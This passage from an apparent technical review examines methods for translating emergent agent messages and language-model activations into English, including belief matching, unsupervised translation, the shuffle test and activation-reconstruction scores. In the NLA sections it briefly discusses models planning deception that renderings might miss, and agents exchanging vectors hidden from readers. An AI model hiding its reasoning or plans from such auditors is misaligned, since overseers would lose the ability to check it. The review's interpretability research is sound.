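The guarantee is also weak unless the match is very close. At *D* = 0.5 it allows a loss of 1, the whole range of the reward, so it is uninformative for any translation that scores 0.5 or more, such as "many" for "hexagon" (0.69). At *D* = 0.02 it still allows a loss of 0.2, though the true loss can be far smaller. For example, a translation scores about 0.02 if it makes the listener 98% sure of something that the original makes certain. In a simple guessing game, that listener would make the same choice and lose nothing.

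Nor does the guarantee work in reverse, since "few" loses no reward in the lever game and has an infinite divergence.

Proposition 2 is about people who play in different ways. Some drivers might report their position on the map, while others report it relative to something else. Suppose the groups share no phrases, and only one group's phrases match the agents' messages with a score of zero. The translator will then use only that group's phrases, however small the group is, whereas ordinary translation would tend to favor the majority's phrases.

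This is an advantage when agents have found a strategy that few people use. But the translator can only choose phrases from its list, and the list for the driving game includes only messages that people sent more than three times. The phrases for a strategy that one pair of workers used in one game could be missing. If they were included, the estimate of when people use them would be based on only a few examples.

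### Colours, birds and driving

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on the driving game and two simpler games. In the simpler games, both players see two colours or two photographs of birds, and the speaker has to indicate one. The list for colours contained single words from a large collection of colour names, and the list for birds contained the 50 most frequent two-word phrases from people's descriptions.

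To score a translation, the researchers gave a listener the translated message and two situations, and the listener had to guess which situation the speaker was in. The listener was a trained agent for translations from English into vectors, and a simple statistical model of a human listener for translations from vectors into English. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Game | Direction | Ordinary translation | Belief matching | Same listener, no translation |
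|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Vectors to English | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Colours | English to vectors | 70% | 73% | 100% |
| Birds | Vectors to English | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Birds | English to vectors | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Driving | Vectors to English | 45% | 57% | 77% |
| Driving | English to vectors | 45% | 61% | 85% |

Belief matching did better than ordinary translation every time. For colours, the simulated listener did slightly better with translated vectors than with people's words. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a more effective way of naming colours than people use, and that the translation preserved it. In the driving game, belief matching's advantage over chance was only 7 points when translating in one direction and 11 in the other.

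The scores for English are limited evidence because they came from a simulated listener, which agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% of the time on birds and driving. If these rates also hold for translated messages, people would have scored between 69% and 97% on colours. The low figure assumes that the listener was right in every disagreement, and the high figure assumes that it was wrong in as many as possible. For driving, the range is 34% to 80%, which includes results well below chance. The true figures are probably not at either extreme, but these scores don't establish that people would understand the driving translations at all.

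The simulated listener and the translator learned from the same collections of human messages how people use words. If both learned the same mistake about a phrase, it would raise the score. Giving the translations to new people would avoid this.

A second test in the driving game measured how well an agent drove alongside a person. The researchers replayed the person's moves and messages from a recorded game and translated the messages for the agent. The average reward was 1.35 with random translations, 1.49 with ordinary translation and 1.54 with belief matching, compared with 1.93 for two agents using their own language. Belief matching closed about a third of the gap between random translation and a shared language. But most of the driving evidently didn't depend on understanding the messages, since agents completed 64% of games even with random translations, against 67% with either of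 the other methods.

The translations look sensible for the simpler games. The best phrases for one bird were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", which suggests that the agents distinguish birds by size and colour. The translations for one colour were "magenta", "hot", "rose", "violet" and "purple". "Hot" presumably appears because people say "hot pink" and the list allows only single words.

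### Differences that the score can't detect

A score of zero means that two messages support the same beliefs about a particular set of situations. In the driving game, a situation consists of the car's position and direction, its goal and the map. "You first" is an offer to wait, but the situation doesn't include willingness to wait. If people say "you first" only when they are just short of the intersection, the method gives it the same meaning as "I am just short of the intersection". For one driving situation, the best-scoring translations were "you first", "following" and "going down", which English speakers would not normally use interchangeably.

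The score can't separate Quine's rabbits from undetached rabbit parts either, provided that speakers use the two sentences equally often in each situation.

The mismatch score also depends on how common the situations are, even if neither language changes. When the hexagon and the small many-sided shape are equally common, translating "hexagon" as "many" scores 0.69. The score falls to about 0.11 if hexagons are nine times as common, and rises to 2.3 if they are nine times as rare. If every large bird in a collection is also dark, no score based on that collection can show whether a vector is about size or colour.

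The fixed list of phrases also means that the translator picks the phrase with the lowest score even if every phrase on the list is bad. Unlike an NLA, belief matching can reveal this problem. If the lowest score is high, researchers know that nothing on the list fits, and they could have the translator leave the message untranslated.

In *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a student review, Zaiem and Bennequin (2019) argue that measures based on human categories are biased, since agents that start from raw images have no reason to use categories like "dog" and "car". They propose measuring how much a message reduces the listener's uncertainty, which requires no human phrases. This measure is useful for checking whether a message is informative, but it can't assess a translation, because "hexagon" and "few" both remove all of the listener's uncertainty even though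 only one of them gives the listener a true belief.

Belief matching also doesn't separate a speaker's mistakes from what a message means. Suppose one in ten birds that people call ravens is really a crow. A vector that agents send with the same error rate matches "raven" perfectly. A vector that they send only for ravens matches it less well, with a score of about 0.11, because a bird that people call a raven might be a crow. The more accurate agent therefore gets the worse translation score. This is the disjunction problem again, because the score compares what messages indicate, and a speaker's errors are part of that.

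### Is agreement about situations enough?

Andreas and colleagues can reply that a translation has nothing else to get right. Their talk starts from Davidson's view that the meaning of a sentence is its truth conditions, the situations in which it would be true. They replace these with the probabilities of the situations in which speakers use the sentence, and then with the belief it produces in a listener. These probabilities exist for vectors as well as sentences. On this view, two messages that agree in every possible situation mean the same thing, so a translator misses nothing by treating them alike. Armstrong gave a similar answer to the puzzle about rabbit parts.

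The first replacement is the doubtful one, because people don't say everything that is true. Suppose agents send a vector whenever they are in the intersection, while people say "in intersection" only as they enter it. Both messages are true in the same places, but a listener can also infer from the English phrase that the car has just arrived. Belief matching would therefore penalise a translation that Davidson would accept. That penalty is reasonable if the goal is to predict where the car is, but too strict if the goal is to capture the message's literal meaning.

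The reply is stronger as practical advice. To find out whether a vector is about size or colour, researchers can add large pale birds and recalculate the scores. To test for willingness to wait, they can record which drivers wait and include that in the situation. The test can include any difference that people can name and observe, provided the game can produce cases that separate the alternatives. Differences that nobody has thought to include remain untested.

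This would take far more work for a language model. Andreas and colleagues suggest using the same method to translate what any encoder conveys about its input. If the situations are prompts, the method yields only claims about the prompt. To separate the three readings of the Russian case, a situation would also have to include the user's first language, whether someone had translated the text, and the language of the model's eventual reply. Researchers could collect texts for which they know all three, but they could not do this for every question an auditor might ask. They would still have to decide how common each kind of text should be.

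### Later translators

Most later work still relies on shared situations but changes other parts of the method. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), Andreas and Klein compare messages by the objects they are true of, both in the original game and in other possible games. This let them study the structure of messages as well as their meaning. They found, for example, that a single linear transformation could negate a message vector, turning a message for "red" into one for "not red". A dictionary that lists each message separately can't represent this regularity.

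Other researchers train the translator on known answers. *Grounded Language Acquisition From Object and Action Imagery* (2023) uses machine translation and a standard classifier to turn agents' symbols into the class labels of the pictures. Labels make success easy to measure, but they may leave out information the agents needed to convey. In the agents' game, the wrong pictures could belong to the same class as the target, so the agents sometimes had to communicate something that no class label expresses.

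UniReps' *Neural Babel* describes a translator that learns from rules instead of labels. A speaker network sees five objects, some of them selected by a rule such as "red and circle", and sends a listener network a vector of 12 numbers. The listener has to identify the selected objects, and the two networks did this with 99.6% accuracy. Another network then learned to translate the vectors into rules and produced exactly the right rule 38% of the time.

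That figure understates the translator's success, because the speaker sees which objects are selected but not the rule that selected them. If the only blue object is also the only triangle, the speaker can't tell whether the rule was "blue" or "triangle". Counting any rule that selects the right objects as correct raises the score to 43% of all messages. Only 61% of the translations were meaningful rules, and 71% of those selected the right objects. A rule that fits always exists, and the listener could nearly always find the objects from the vector, so most of the failures are due to the translator.

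The vectors also contained more than the rules. Two vectors for the same rule were hardly more alike than two for different rules, with average similarities of 0.91 and 0.87. After UniReps subtracted the average of all vectors, the similarities were 0.25 and −0.07, so the rule affected the vectors, but two vectors for the same rule were still far from identical. A translator that has only learned to name rules will leave out the rest of the content, which might describe the particular objects in view.

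Researchers can translate a message into an image instead of a list of phrases. *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) examines agents' messages by generating images from them. The agents played a demanding game, with eight symbols per message and 128 candidate photographs. Images can show features that have no English name, but they must also show some background and colour, even if the message conveyed nothing about either. Researchers would therefore need to generate several images from one message and look for what stays the same.

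Teaching agents a human language from the start can also avoid much of the translation problem. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to act, to describe what they observe in words, and to understand such descriptions. These agents outperformed agents that had developed their own code, and they cooperated better with new partners. In a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an encoder turns people's free-form messages into short vectors, and the agent learns to act on those, including vectors for messages it has never seen. Neither approach helps with a network that has already developed its own code.

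Shared situations are sometimes enough for learning to translate between human languages. In *Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (2018), two agents that each have their own human language learn to translate by playing a game with pictures, without paired sentences. Researchers can compare the results with translations by bilingual people, but they have no such independent check for neuralese. If they also have no record of the situations, a translator has to find patterns in the messages themselves. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) attempt something closer to this in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*.

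### Does the listener share the belief?

The formula for belief describes what an ideal listener would conclude if it knew exactly how the speaker uses each message. Real agents may not know this. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) points out that most studies check only whether agents coordinate, not whether they interpret their messages the same way. If the agents interpret them differently, one vector needs two translations, one for what it reveals about the sender and one for what the receiver takes from it.

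Sometimes the receiver ignores the message. Belief matching would still translate the accidental messages in Lowe's games as announcements of a plan, so researchers also have to change the message and see whether the receiver responds.

Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, tested two language models that each held one of the two facts needed to answer a question. The sender compressed its internal state into four vectors and passed them to the receiver. Answers were correct 80.8% of the time with the right message, but only 46.8% of the time with a message from a different question. The receiver was therefore using the message's specific content, not just the presence of a message.

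This experiment shows that the content matters, but not what it is. To find out by matching beliefs, researchers could sample other facts that the sender might have held and check whether the vectors and a proposed English sentence make the same ones more likely. The hard part would be estimating how likely the sender is to produce a particular set of vectors for each fact. Methods like this are increasingly needed because developers increasingly let language-model agents exchange vectors for intermediate steps and keep ordinary language for where people need to check the work, as *Beyond tokens* (2026) describes.

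## Translating from structure alone

Belief matching needs a record of the situations in which speakers use each message. Many internal messages have no such record and no paired English sentences, so a translator has only a collection of messages and a separate collection of English texts. The patterns within each collection can still be enough to match the two, and researchers have translated between English and French this way.

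### Three sentences of Welsh

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. A reader knows four facts in English: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysids (tiny crustaceans). The reader also has three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", which state three of these facts.

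"Bwytaodd" occurs in every Welsh sentence, as "eat" does in every English one. Only one sentence in each language names the same animal twice, so "siarc" must mean shark. "Eog" occurs with "siarc", so it means salmon, which leaves herring for "bennog". This translation is roughly right, and it can be worked out without observing any fish. It depends mostly on the sentence in which sharks eat sharks. Without that sentence, "siarc", "eog" and "bennog" could just as well mean salmon, herring and mysids, each one step further down the food chain.

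The general method starts with a family of candidate translators and a prior, which gives every English text a probability according to how plausible it is as a translation. If *f* is a candidate, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*m*</sub> are the recorded messages and ρ is the prior, the method chooses the *f* with the highest value of

ρ(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>)) × ρ(*f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>)) × … × ρ(*f*(*x*<sub>*m*</sub>)).

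A language model can supply the prior, because its probabilities reflect facts about the world as well as grammar. GPT-3 assigns a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times the probability of a calf nursing from its father, so a translation that confuses the two parents gets a lower prior probability whenever it describes a calf nursing.

Mistranslations also have to be consistent with the rest of the text. In another example, a speaker has just come back from a reef with a lot of sea turtles. If the first paragraph is mistranslated with "ocean basin" instead of "reef", it is as plausible on its own as the correct version. But the second paragraph still mentions the reef, and the probability GPT-3 assigns to the whole text falls from about 10<sup>−22</sup> to 10<sup>−26</sup>. Writing "basin" in both paragraphs gives about 10<sup>−25</sup>, presumably because GPT-3 has learned that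 turtles don't live in deep basins. The hope is that over enough text, every seriously wrong translator eventually produces something implausible.

### Left and right

Translating from structure alone fails if the recorded messages are symmetrical. Suppose we have worked out every word of a language except "tam" and "rul", and know that one means "left" and the other "right". The recordings contain four sentences, each appearing equally often.

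| Recorded sentence, partly translated | If "tam" means left | If "tam" means right |
|---|---|---|
| Tam is the opposite of rul | Left is the opposite of right | Right is the opposite of left |
| Rul is the opposite of tam | Right is the opposite of left | Left is the opposite of right |
| Turn tam, then rul | Turn left, then right | Turn right, then left |
| Turn rul, then tam | Turn right, then left | Turn left, then right |

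Both translators produce the same four English sentences in a different order, so the product of the sentences' probabilities is the same whatever prior we use. Neither more recordings of these sentences nor a better language model will help us tell which translator is right. Yet the translations have opposite meanings, and a driver who relied on the wrong one would take the wrong turn at every junction.

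If we now add the sentence "Most people write with their rul hand", and the prior makes "right hand" 100 times as likely there as "left hand", the translator that renders "rul" as "right" is favored by 100 to 1.

The rival translation can still fit if we also change how it translates other words, as Quine's proxy functions do. If "write with" means "write with the hand opposite", the new sentence is true on both translations. Structure alone can't exclude this. The method rejects it only because the family of translators leaves it out, or because the prior gives such clumsy English a low probability.

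The extra sentence also helps only if the speakers are mostly right-handed. If most of them were left-handed, the same calculation would favour the wrong translator by the same 100 to 1, and that translator's output would still read well. Seeing one person follow an instruction to turn "tam" would show which translator is right without any assumption about handedness.

A richer language has fewer rival translations, because each fact that connects a word to others is another chance for a wrong translation to sound odd. But most of these facts have to hold in both worlds.

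### How much structure is enough?

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified language in which every sentence says that one thing stands in some relation to another, like "sharks eat salmon". English has *n* things, and the unknown language has words for *r* of them. Each thing has *d* relations on average. The agreement α is the probability that the two languages are forced to match on whether a given relation holds. Otherwise they match only by chance. With at least 99% probability, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most a constant times

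log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) √(*r* log *n* / *m*).

The second term shrinks as the number of recorded sentences, *m*, grows. The first doesn't, because it comes from ambiguities in the languages themselves, such as several triangles of relations that look alike. Only more relations or more agreement can reduce it. Because α is squared, if the agreement is halved, each thing needs four times as many relations to keep the first term the same size.

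The constants in the full theorem are large. Suppose the two languages have the same *n* things, agree completely, and relate half of all possible pairs. Even with unlimited recordings, the theorem guarantees nothing until *n* reaches about 4,300. At 100,000 things, it guarantees an error of at most 6%. These are worst-case limits. The researchers also simulated languages with ten things or fewer, and translation became more accurate as the unknown language gained words.

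The theorem's assumptions matter more than its constants. It assumes that a correct translator exists and belongs to the family. Goldwasser and colleagues define "correct" by imagining a mermaid who is fluent in both English and the language of whales. This definition assumes that there is a fact of the matter about which translation is correct, which Quine denied. The theorem also assumes that someone can find the best-scoring translator, although even nine words and ten things allow 3,628,800 possible translators.

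The relations are random as well, and large random networks of relations rarely have symmetries like the one between left and right. In effect, the theorem assumes that such pairs are rare. Human languages have many near-symmetrical pairs, such as "left" and "right" or "buy" and "sell", and telling them apart may require particular facts.

A second model replaces the assumption that sentences have parts with the assumption that some texts are nonsense in both languages, such as a claim to have died three times tomorrow. Wrong translators can then be detected by the nonsense they produce. The error is at most a constant times *b*/(α*N*), where *b* is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one translator in the family, α is now the share of texts that are nonsense, and *N* is the number of recorded texts or the number of texts in the language, whichever is smaller. A flexible translator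 therefore needs far more data than a simple one, because it can be wrong in more ways without producing nonsense.

### Neuralese without a dictionary

Levy and colleagues tried this kind of translation on agents trained to communicate about photographs. The sender saw one photograph and sent six symbols from a vocabulary of 64. The receiver then picked the correct photograph out of ten 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the other nine. The researchers started with a translation system already trained on English. They then trained it on the agents' messages and on English captions, without indicating which caption went with which message, partly by having it translate sentences into the other language and back.

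Levy and colleagues scored each translation by comparing it with five human captions of the photograph and keeping the best match. The BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, was between 6.1 and 9.2, compared with 0.07 for messages from untrained agents. These scores are low by the standards of ordinary translation, but the same method scored only 5.7 on Chinese captions.

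The comparison with untrained agents shows that the messages of trained agents have some structure the system can use, but not how much of the score depends on the content of each message. A fluent stock phrase like "a man standing in a field" would overlap with many captions whatever the message was. The near-zero score for untrained agents suggests that the output hardly resembled captions at all, so this baseline doesn't account for such overlap. Scoring each translation against the captions of some other photograph would measure it.

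On a second measure, of how well a text fits the picture itself, human captions scored 0.29, the best translations 0.19 and untrained agents 0.15. The best translations were less than a third of the way from the untrained agents to the human captions. The translations tended to capture the main subject but sometimes added unrelated details. One ended with "and a mouse" although the photograph showed no mouse. The researchers attribute this addition to the system having learned how long captions usually are.

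The two languages also shared their subject matter by design, because the captions described the same collection of photographs that the agents saw. Captions of paintings or news photographs would have given the system less information for matching the two languages.

### Aligning two vector spaces

A set of vectors has a structure, since some are closer together than others. A text embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, and search engines use embeddings to find texts on similar subjects. Two embedding models usually give the same text unrelated vectors, but the distances between the vectors for many texts may follow a similar pattern in both models.

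Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* to translate vectors from one model's space into another's. They took a million vectors from each model, computed from different texts, so the translator had no matched pairs to learn from. They trained it against a second network that learned to distinguish translated vectors from real ones. They also trained the translator to recover the original vector after translating it into the other space and back, and to preserve the similarities between vectors.

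For each translated vector, the researchers then looked for the closest of 8,192 real vectors in the target space. For translations between models built on different base networks, the closest vector was the right one 82% to 100% of the time. Random guessing would be right about once in 8,000 tries.

This is strong evidence that structure alone can be enough, but the result is fragile. In a test with two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy, and Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs. Someone with no pairs would need another way to tell which runs had succeeded. Removing either the round-trip requirement or the similarity requirement reduced accuracy to zero.

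The average similarity between translated vectors and the correct ones is a poor measure of whether a translator finds the right matches. For one pair of models, it was 0.83 both for the new translator, which found the right match 84% of the time, and for an older method, which almost never did. The vectors in that space are probably all fairly similar, so a translation can be close to the right vector and just as close to thousands of others. On medical records, which were unlike the training texts, the new translator's average similarity for the same models was still 0.82, but its accuracy dropped to 1%.

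Jha and colleagues explain their success with the hypothesis that networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective converge on a common geometry. If so, the method works because the models learned from similar text. Its output is another vector, so getting English from it requires a decoder for the second model. Using one, the researchers recovered at least some information from as many as 80% of a set of company emails.

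### The shuffle test

Fluent output doesn't show that a translator is correct. *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) gives three translations of an article written in Santali, a language of eastern India. One is about a religious text, one about a railway line in Patna, and one about children and wild animals. All three are readable, and only someone who knows Santali could tell that the article is about the railway.

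The test requires the translator to translate each segment, such as a paragraph or one animal's turn in an exchange, without access to the others. A judge then compares the translated segments in their true order with the same segments in a random order and picks the more coherent version. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge picks the true order. A translator that invents a fluent paragraph for each segment can't make it fit the others, so it should score about 50%.

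Paradise and colleagues tried the test on translations they could check. Fifteen language models of varying ability translated 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little online text. GPT-5 compared each translation with ten randomly shuffled versions, and saw each pair twice with the positions swapped in case it favoured whichever came first. For single articles, the shuffle score correlated at only 0.54 with a score based on the English version of the article. When each translator's scores were averaged over all the articles, the correlation was 0.96. For ten languages that GPT-5 had invented, it was 0.78. The test therefore seems much better at ranking translators than at checking a single translation.

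A good translator can fail a test of whether its translations make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. Cows, for example, might say little more than "I'm here. Where are you?", and even a perfect translation of that would make equal sense in any order.

Bad translators can also pass the shuffle test. Paradise and colleagues point out that if segments start with increasing numbers, a translator could get a perfect score by translating only the numbers, though they note that a reader would soon notice this. It is harder to notice a translator that consistently swaps "left" and "right". It would turn "Did you turn left?" followed by "No, right" into "Did you turn right?" followed by "No, left", which also makes sense only in that order. The test misses mistakes that fit together in this way, although it catches mistakes that vary from one segment to the next. The fifteen models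 were unlikely to make many mistakes that fit together, since they had either seen some text in the language or received a description of it.

The test also relies on time as one feature of a shared world. It assumes that what comes first in the recording should come first in English.

### Are activations a rich enough language?

A language model can produce as many activations as anyone wants, and because it learned from human writing, it has much in common with English. If an internal state is connected to Dallas, Austin and the Alamo, few English words other than "Texas" have the same connections. For agents that have only driven cars around a small grid, far fewer facts could reveal a wrong translation.

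The prior is the harder requirement to meet, because there is no collection of correct English descriptions of activations and so nobody knows what a plausible one looks like. In an NLA, the summaries of ordinary text and the penalty for departing from them play a similar role, but they encode a guess about what descriptions should look like. Rewarding plausibility also biases a method against surprising messages, which are often the ones an auditor is looking for. Some activations may only track formatting or position, which people rarely write about. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that their mermaid could translate a whale's talk of sonar as "something about echolocation", and an equally vague description may sometimes be the best a decoder can do.

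An NLA's verbaliser is also a very flexible translator. One the size of Gemma-3-27B takes about 430 billion bits to store at 16 bits per parameter. With its original constants, the theorem about shared nonsense would require more than three trillion recorded messages to guarantee anything about a verbaliser this large. That estimate is too pessimistic, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the model and training changes it only to a limited extent, but it shows why simpler maps are attractive. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) aligns embedding spaces with linear transformations, and a linear map between two 768-dimensional spaces has only about 590,000 parameters.

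Embeddings are also a favourable case, because developers train embedding models to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, while an activation only has to be useful to later layers. It is not yet known whether activations can be aligned as well, and symmetry could be a serious problem. Suppose a model represents the truth of a statement along one direction, with true statements at one end and false ones at the other. If the recorded statements include as many true ones as false ones on every topic, reversing the direction leaves the overall pattern unchanged. A translator that used only the pattern could then report every belief as its opposite. A few statements that the model surely believes, such as "2 + 2 = 4", would show which end represents truth.

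The shuffle test is easy to apply to an NLA because the verbaliser reads one activation at a time. But the verbaliser's renderings often quote or describe the text up to that point, which would reveal their order much as numbered segments do. Researchers could remove every claim about the input and shuffle only the claims about what the model believes or plans, but a verbaliser that guessed plausible plans from the text at each point would probably still pass.

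Paradise and colleagues recommend observation over experiment partly because playing recorded sounds to animals is expensive and can harm them. They prove that a translator learned from observations alone can be nearly as good as one learned from experiments, even with a quarter of the budget used for the experiments. Its loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most about 0.05 higher if an observation costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment. The proof gives no guarantee once an observation costs more than about a sixth as much as an experiment. Running a language model on an altered prompt takes about as much compute as running it on the original, so researchers who study networks have little reason to rely on observation alone.

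## Checking a rendering by rebuilding the state from it

An NLA can learn without paired sentences because its reconstruction can always be compared with the original activation. If the vector the reconstructor builds from a rendering is close to the original, the rendering must have carried a good deal of information about it. Similarly, someone who can't read Finnish could check a Finnish translation by asking a second translator to put it back into English. But the check fails if the two translators learned Finnish from each other and both use the word for "left" to mean "right", because sentences about directions will come back intact even though the Finnish is wrong.

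### The reconstruction score

Let *h* be an activation scaled to length 1, and let *ĥ* be the vector that the reconstructor produces from the rendering of *h*. The training objective is to minimize the average squared distance between them, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

Each training step updates both models. In the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the verbaliser writes several renderings of the same activation, and a rendering gets a higher reward the closer its reconstruction is to the original. Training then makes the verbaliser more likely to produce the renderings that scored better than the others. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the renderings. Within a step, the reward is calculated as if the reconstructor were fixed, but over many steps each model adapts to the other.

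Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced *h̄* would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always producing *h̄* gives an average squared distance of 0.5 and the reconstructions reduce this to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. NLAs typically reach an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after their initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as much training as the last.

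FVE is calculated by comparing two vectors, not by checking the claims in the renderings against facts. An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of those claims are true.

### Identifying and characterising claims

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows which state a rendering is about, but not whether the rendering describes that state correctly. Their example rendering contains two claims. The first, that the state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", is an identifying claim because it picks out the state. The second, that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news, is a characterising claim because it is about what the state represents or does.

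The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the words alone. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would leave the reconstruction just as good. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words happened to shift the reconstructed vector.

Characterising claims will often shift the vector, but the reconstructor learns what they indicate from how the verbaliser uses them. If the verbaliser regularly writes "softening bad news" for a certain group of activations, the phrase will help to rebuild them whether or not the model is softening anything. In the Russian case, a verbaliser that regularly wrote "the user is a native speaker of Russian" would score higher with that phrase than with "someone translated this text from Russian", even if the model actually represented the text as a translation.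 Belief matching could penalise this mistake, because it estimates the meaning of a phrase from how people use it. The main stage of NLA training doesn't check whether the verbaliser and reconstructor use phrases as others do, though the penalty for unusual wording limits how far their usage can drift.

Reconstruction may also reward good characterisations. A rendering is limited to about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that describing the model's internal processing may use them more efficiently than quoting the prompt. If a plan to deceive someone takes up a large part of an activation, a rendering that never mentions the plan will reconstruct the activation badly. But this only rewards the verbaliser for writing something that regularly accompanies the plan. That could be "deception" or "careful wording", provided that the reconstructor has learned how to interpret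 it.

### How little a wrong detail costs

Even an ordinary factual error can lower the score only slightly. Suppose an activation is √0.99 *t* + √0.01 *n*, where *t* and *n* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that represent a text's topic and a person's name. The topic then accounts for 99% of the activation's squared length and the name for 1%. If a rendering gets the topic right but reverses the name component, the rebuilt activation is √0.99 *t* − √0.01 *n*. The cosine of the angle between the two activations is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, where 1 would mean they point the same way.

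For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so it is 0.04 here. If the rendering leaves out the name, the cosine is about 0.995 and the squared distance about 0.01. So the right name scores better than no name, and no name scores better than the wrong one. But these differences are small compared with NLAs' usual errors. In the NLA that Denamganaï tested, reconstructions were about 22 degrees off the original, a squared distance of about 0.15.

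Joint training can remove even this small penalty. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best possible reconstruction from a text points in the direction of the average of all the activations that the text goes with. Suppose the verbaliser can't read the name from the activation and guesses, so that the name component is right half the time and reversed half the time. The average then has no name component, so the reconstructor learns to ignore names, and a wrong name gives no worse a reconstruction than the right one. If the guesses were right 75% of the time, the reconstructor would do best to include about half of the name component. This could be one reason why NLAs invent details so freely, since false details aren't penalised once the reconstructor has learned to ignore them.

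Lek and colleagues point out that some true information also goes unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A rendering that correctly places it on the east–west line rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, so the average squared distance is 2 whatever direction the reconstructor picks, the same as with no text. If a model represented agreement and disagreement with a statement as opposite directions, a rendering that mentioned a firm opinion without specifying which could go unrewarded for the same reason.

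### A rendering against its near copies

Denamganaï measured how false claims affect the score in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The reconstructor turns each candidate description into a vector, and the test picks the description whose vector is closest to the real activation. This method has two advantages over a human reader, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbaliser and the comparison uses the activation itself.

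For each of 40 conversations, the verbaliser's rendering was compared with eight renderings of other conversations, and it won all 320 comparisons. It was then compared with near copies of itself in which another model had changed a single claim. In one copy, "trademark" became "copyright" and the other eight claims stayed the same. The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error is 6.7 percentage points, from 35 conversations, so the result is compatible with no preference. The judge also picked the right activation out of 40 about equally often with either version, 94.9% of the time with the altered copies and 95.0% with the originals.

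Changing one word hardly increased the total error because it moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error of 22 degrees. In a right-angled triangle with short sides of 22 and 1.6, the long side is about 22.06. A rival rendering with one false claim increased the error by an average of 0.06 degrees, and a rendering of a different conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the score penalised a faithful rewording about thirty times as much as a false claim in the original wording.

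The 60.2% figure doesn't measure how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones, because Denamganaï assumes that the verbaliser's original claims are true, and many of them probably weren't. When a rival replaces one false claim with another, even a perfect judge of truth has no reason to prefer either. If only a fifth of the claims had been true before they were altered, a perfect judge that guessed in the other cases would also score 60%. The angles don't depend on the original claims being true, and they show that changing one claim has little effect on the reconstruction.

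The reconstructor may still respond slightly to meaning. When Denamganaï swapped in single words mechanically, without making sure that a claim changed, the original rendering beat the altered one between 48% and 51% of the time. Denamganaï also trained a small classifier on the reconstructor's output, and it separated original renderings from superficially changed ones much better than the usual distance did. Nobody has yet tried that classifier on the altered renderings with one false claim.

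### Flipping claims one at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested which claims in a rendering the reconstruction depends on. He took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA's renderings of web text. A language model replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative, leaving the rest of the rendering unchanged, and he measured how far the reconstruction score fell. On his scale, 0 is a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 is a perfect one. The unedited renderings averaged 0.84.

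Flipping a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the claims. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. An earlier editing model made the share look about seven times as large because it often rewrote the surrounding words as well.

Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because reconstruction is insensitive. In a control test, it detected only 28% of the topics that the activations contained. If flipping misses specific facts at the same rate, the true share would be 7% or 8%, though the two rates could easily differ. Repetition may also hide some dependence, because when a rendering implies the same fact in three places, changing one leaves two that still imply it.

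Most of the score seems to come from the general subject, which many words convey together. Paraphrased renderings kept 89% of their score, but renderings with their content words masked kept only 4%. Dingeto trained simple classifiers to read the activations directly, and these were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist. Many of the specifics may therefore not be in the activation in any easily readable form, in which case those that a verbaliser supplies are made up.

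If a claim fails the flip test, a good reconstruction score doesn't support it. The failure isn't evidence that the claim is false, though, because a true claim may also have no effect on the reconstruction.

### An NLA that learned from false descriptions

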